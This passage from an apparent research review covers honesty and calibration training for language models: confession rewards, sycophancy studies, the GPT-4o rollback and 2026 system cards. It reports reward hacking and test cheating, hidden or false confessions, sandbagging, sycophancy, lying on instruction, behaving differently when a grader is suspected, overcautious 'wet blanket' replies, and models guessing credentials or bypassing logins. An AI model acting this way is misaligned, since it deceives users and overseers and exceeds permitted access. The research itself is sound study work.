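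DCPO's advantage in accuracy also came mostly from small competition sets. On AIME 2024 it solved 41.6% of problems and RLCR solved 32.8%, but on the much larger MATH-500 both reached 90.2%, with almost the same ECE. The results on code do support the method. Across three benchmarks, DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.175, compared with 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR. RLCR had barely reduced accuracy in Damani and colleagues' own experiments, so how much a developer gains from separation probably depends on the model and the task.

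DCPO's confidence reward is a weak point because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper score. Its target blends the group's accuracy with the result of the individual answer. If the two have equal weight and 60% of a group's answers are right, a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward by stating 80% confidence, the target for a right answer. Using only the group's accuracy as the target would remove this distortion, but in the DCPO experiments it raised ECE to 0.209, perhaps because the reward no longer encouraged the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. A developer could keep DCPO's separate updates and use a proper score instead of absolute error.

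### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) extends the idea of separate rewards to reports of things a confidence figure doesn't show, such as whether the model ignored an instruction or found a way to cheat a test. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty alone, and the grade never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

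OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the confession step was used in 25% of training cases. On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess 22% of its misbehavior.

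The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they still expect honest confessions to earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If the model cheats and then denies it, the denial might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. But the model can instead show exactly how it cheated, which is much easier than solving the problem. If the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

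An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words, which often fooled the judge. The judge's ability to catch bad answers fell during training. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet the model's rate of confessing when it had missed the required word count rose to nearly 100%. This is the best evidence for the method, because the two rewards came from the same flawed judge and pushed the answer and the confession in opposite directions. However, the experiment concerns a fault that is very easy to demonstrate.

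Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to list the misbehavior as a failure to meet an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Most of the apparent failures on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

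These gains don't necessarily mean that the model became more honest. The tests gave it reasons to misbehave in the answer, but no obvious reason to hide the misbehavior in the confession. A model that had only become more thorough would also replace "unsure" with a definite admission. To separate honesty from thoroughness, researchers would need a setting where the model knowingly gives false confessions before training, and then show that training reduces them. OpenAI's finding that the remaining failures came almost entirely from confusion fits either explanation.

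The incentive to confess also depends on the kind of fault. An admission is easy to check, but a false statement that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the original answer. Suppose the judge would notice an omitted fault 1% of the time, but misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark it as inaccurate 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores higher by leaving the fault out and confessing to a few trivial ones. This is most likely with subtle faults in work that the judge barely understands. Giving the judge more time and computing power than the model would help, as would a much larger penalty for leaving out something serious.

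For factual questions, confessions are limited mainly by what the model knows. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* notes that a model can't confess to a false statement that it believes. If it wrongly believes that the first economics prize dates from 1968, an honest confession will report no error. The list of uncertainties could help when the model has doubts, but the judge grades how well the list covers them, not whether any stated probability is calibrated. Training the confidence figure would still require a proper scoring rule.

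Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, because they follow a fixed structure. Barak and colleagues regard them as a complement to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Their first comparison mostly measured whether a monitor could detect the influence of hints and biases. Confessions often did worse than the written reasoning, but sometimes did better. OpenAI describes the method as a way to reveal bad behavior, not to prevent it. A developer can use an honest confession to find and fix the reward that encouraged cheating, but until then the user still receives the bad answer.

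## Evidence from deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and changed one reward at a time. Companies train deployed assistants on many rewards at once and disclose only part of the training process, so outsiders can rarely tell which reward made a model overconfident or sycophantic. Released models can still show whether these problems appear at full scale and whether a company's own tests detect them.

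### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023. They compare the model before and after post-training, which included RLHF, on the same subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. OpenAI grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

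The plots are based on GPT-4's token probabilities, so they don't show that RLHF makes a model overstate its confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. The plots also compare only the start and end of post-training, which involves more than training on preferences. Their ECE covers all four answer options, so it isn't comparable with figures that cover only the answer the model chose.

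One model is weak evidence for the general claim that RLHF harms calibration, and developers have published little since that would test it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results for dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Most of those benchmarks already score answers as right or wrong, so to measure calibration a developer would only have to record the model's confidence.

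### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

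OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published guidelines, and that users like. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT replies. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' votes probably amplified the shift. As with a style bonus, an added reward can outweigh an existing one that hasn't changed.

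This episode is evidence about user approval as a source of judgement, not evidence against the comparison format, because a thumbs-up is a vote on a single reply. The people voting had written the prompts themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to do the most harm in that situation. OpenAI did not disclose its primary signal. If it was a reward model fitted to comparisons, as in the company's original RLHF pipeline, then comparisons had been restraining sycophancy and votes on single replies undid that restraint.

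OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

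The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs votes, choices in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, so it relied on users' judgement, as the new reward did. If users like being flattered, a model trained to please them will also do well in a test that measures how much they like it. The side-by-side comparisons evidently didn't reveal the problem either. A useful check needs a different source of judgement, such as an answer key or an expert who knows that the user is wrong. OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when user trials looked good.

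The company published this causal explanation as an early assessment a week after the rollout ended. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

### When the model knows who is asking

OpenAI also noted that memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also audited preference data, tested how added context affects sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They reused the 3,298 messages from their experiment with model judges. Each message comes from one of 953 invented users and contains a claim that is invalid, contested or impossible to verify. The models answered each message both on its own and after added context, such as a one-paragraph user profile or a 32,000-token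 conversation.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then a personal conversation | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

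Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase in agreement doesn't come from just adding a paragraph about a person. Personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different user, perhaps because they set a friendlier tone. The user's own profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that distance weakens the profile's influence, or that a personal conversation already contains most of the same information.

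The models differed widely. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 points in the much older GPT-4o Mini. Even without added context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. That rate also varied with the user's manner, averaging 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

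A language model graded the replies, and it matched the verdict of five experts on 92.9% of 99 separate examples. Its errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common with a profile than without one. A bigger limitation is that the profiles are synthetic and explicit, while a real assistant's memory may be sparse or irrelevant. The researchers describe the test as a measure of sensitivity, not an estimate of how often this happens to real users.

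Each model's weights were the same in every condition, so a model can do well on a sycophancy test that omits user profiles and still defer to a user whose profile it has read. A developer could add profiles to the training prompts and keep the same answer key, since the date of the first economics prize, 1969, doesn't depend on who is asking. Human raters who read the profile might be swayed by it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose changing the context instead of the training, by summarizing profiles differently or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction.

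### Honesty in the 2026 system cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It shows that different measures of honesty can give very different results.

On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones, slightly less than half of the extra answers were right. They barely lower the score with a one-point penalty per error, but would clearly lower it under the three-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues pair with a 75% confidence threshold.

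In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 scored as less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The audit uses one model to play the user in about 4,100 simulated sessions and another to score the results. In training episodes, Mythos 5.1's final account also contradicted what it had done at or near the lowest rate of any Claude model since Opus 4.6. That rate has a firmer basis than most measures of honesty because a grader can compare the model's account with a record of its actions.

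But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt instructed it to lie, it complied more often if it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. A model can get better at resisting pressure from a user's opinion while getting worse at resisting a different kind of pressure, such as an operator's instruction.

More recent Anthropic models have done well on the audit, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model the company had tested. The audit covers several dozen kinds of behavior, so a high overall score doesn't reveal how well a model reports its uncertainty. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tended to overrate small variations on existing work.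 "Calibrated" is used loosely here, because the finding was a judgement of the model's research advice, not a comparison of probabilities with outcomes. A developer would also struggle to write an answer key for how novel an idea is.

Another weakness of the audit is that its judge, Mythos 5, was also a Claude model. Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The company reduces this problem by using audit scores mainly to compare models with each other, but a bias that favors all Claude models equally would still inflate their absolute scores.

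Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reports that by the end of training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in about 5% of episodes designed to train alignment or helpful, honest and harmless behavior, although the prompts had not told it about one. OpenAI tracks similar reasoning, and six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

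### Too much disagreement

Developers who train against sycophancy can overcorrect. Anthropic reported that hallucination and sycophancy had improved markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies that are too discouraging or moralizing. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than Mythos 5 but more of a wet blanket.

In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models add caveats or small objections even when a plain yes or no would be right. In Horn's account, Opus 5.5 often rejects the literal version of a claim and then grants a weaker one, with little regard to whether the claim is true. Horn wonders whether training against sycophancy is responsible, or whether reinforcement learning rewarded the appearance of nuance. This is one user's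 impression. If hedges do appear as often on true claims as on false ones, they are no better than chance as a confidence signal (an AUROC of 0.5).

A sycophancy test made up entirely of doubtful claims can't show whether a model also objects to valid ones. A model that objected to everything would get a perfect score of 0% inappropriate agreement on the messages in the Meta profile test. Developers need to include valid claims as well, as Meta's audit of preference data did.

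micjm's blog post *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (2026) also offers a little evidence on what voters currently reward. The blogger took about 3,000 contests between AI agents from a public leaderboard, removed the agents' names, and had an outside rater pick the more condescending reply in each. Of the 12 models, Opus 5.5 ranked as the most condescending and GPT-6.2 Sol as the least. Models that users voted higher on the leaderboard tended to be more condescending, with a correlation of 0.57, but confidence, judged by the same rater, did not rise with leaderboard rank.

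With 12 models, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.86, and micjm notes that more capable models may simply condescend more. The result for confidence still suggests that sounding sure is not what puts a current model at the top of a leaderboard, even though raters and reward models penalized hedges in the audits. It doesn't rule out that voters prefer the more confident of two otherwise identical replies, because the models differ in much more than tone.

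### What the companies say they reward

Developers describe the behavior they want in more detail than the rewards they use to get it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the company's components of honesty. They include asserting only what the model believes, not guessing when confidence is low, and not giving vague or heavily hedged answers to avoid controversy. A developer could use a scoring rule, a reward for abstaining, or raters' choices to train a model not to guess, and in theory each would produce a different model.

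Developers still use human preferences alongside other training signals. Anthropic employs crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The rewards OpenAI listed in 2025 included correctness and whether users like an answer, and its later work on confessions added a separate reward for admitting faults.

The Mythos 5.1 card also describes a problem with rewarding task completion. A small fraction of the training tasks that required the model to use a computer's graphical interface opened on a login screen without supplying a password. The reward favored attempts that guessed common credentials or bypassed the login. When Anthropic tested for this behavior on computer tasks that had not shown this fault in training, every production Claude model looked for credentials in every attempt. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use environments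 either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training.

Anthropic had tested the environments for loopholes before using them, but the older models it tested with weren't capable enough to find every loophole. A check that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, so the developer has to test it again with each new model.
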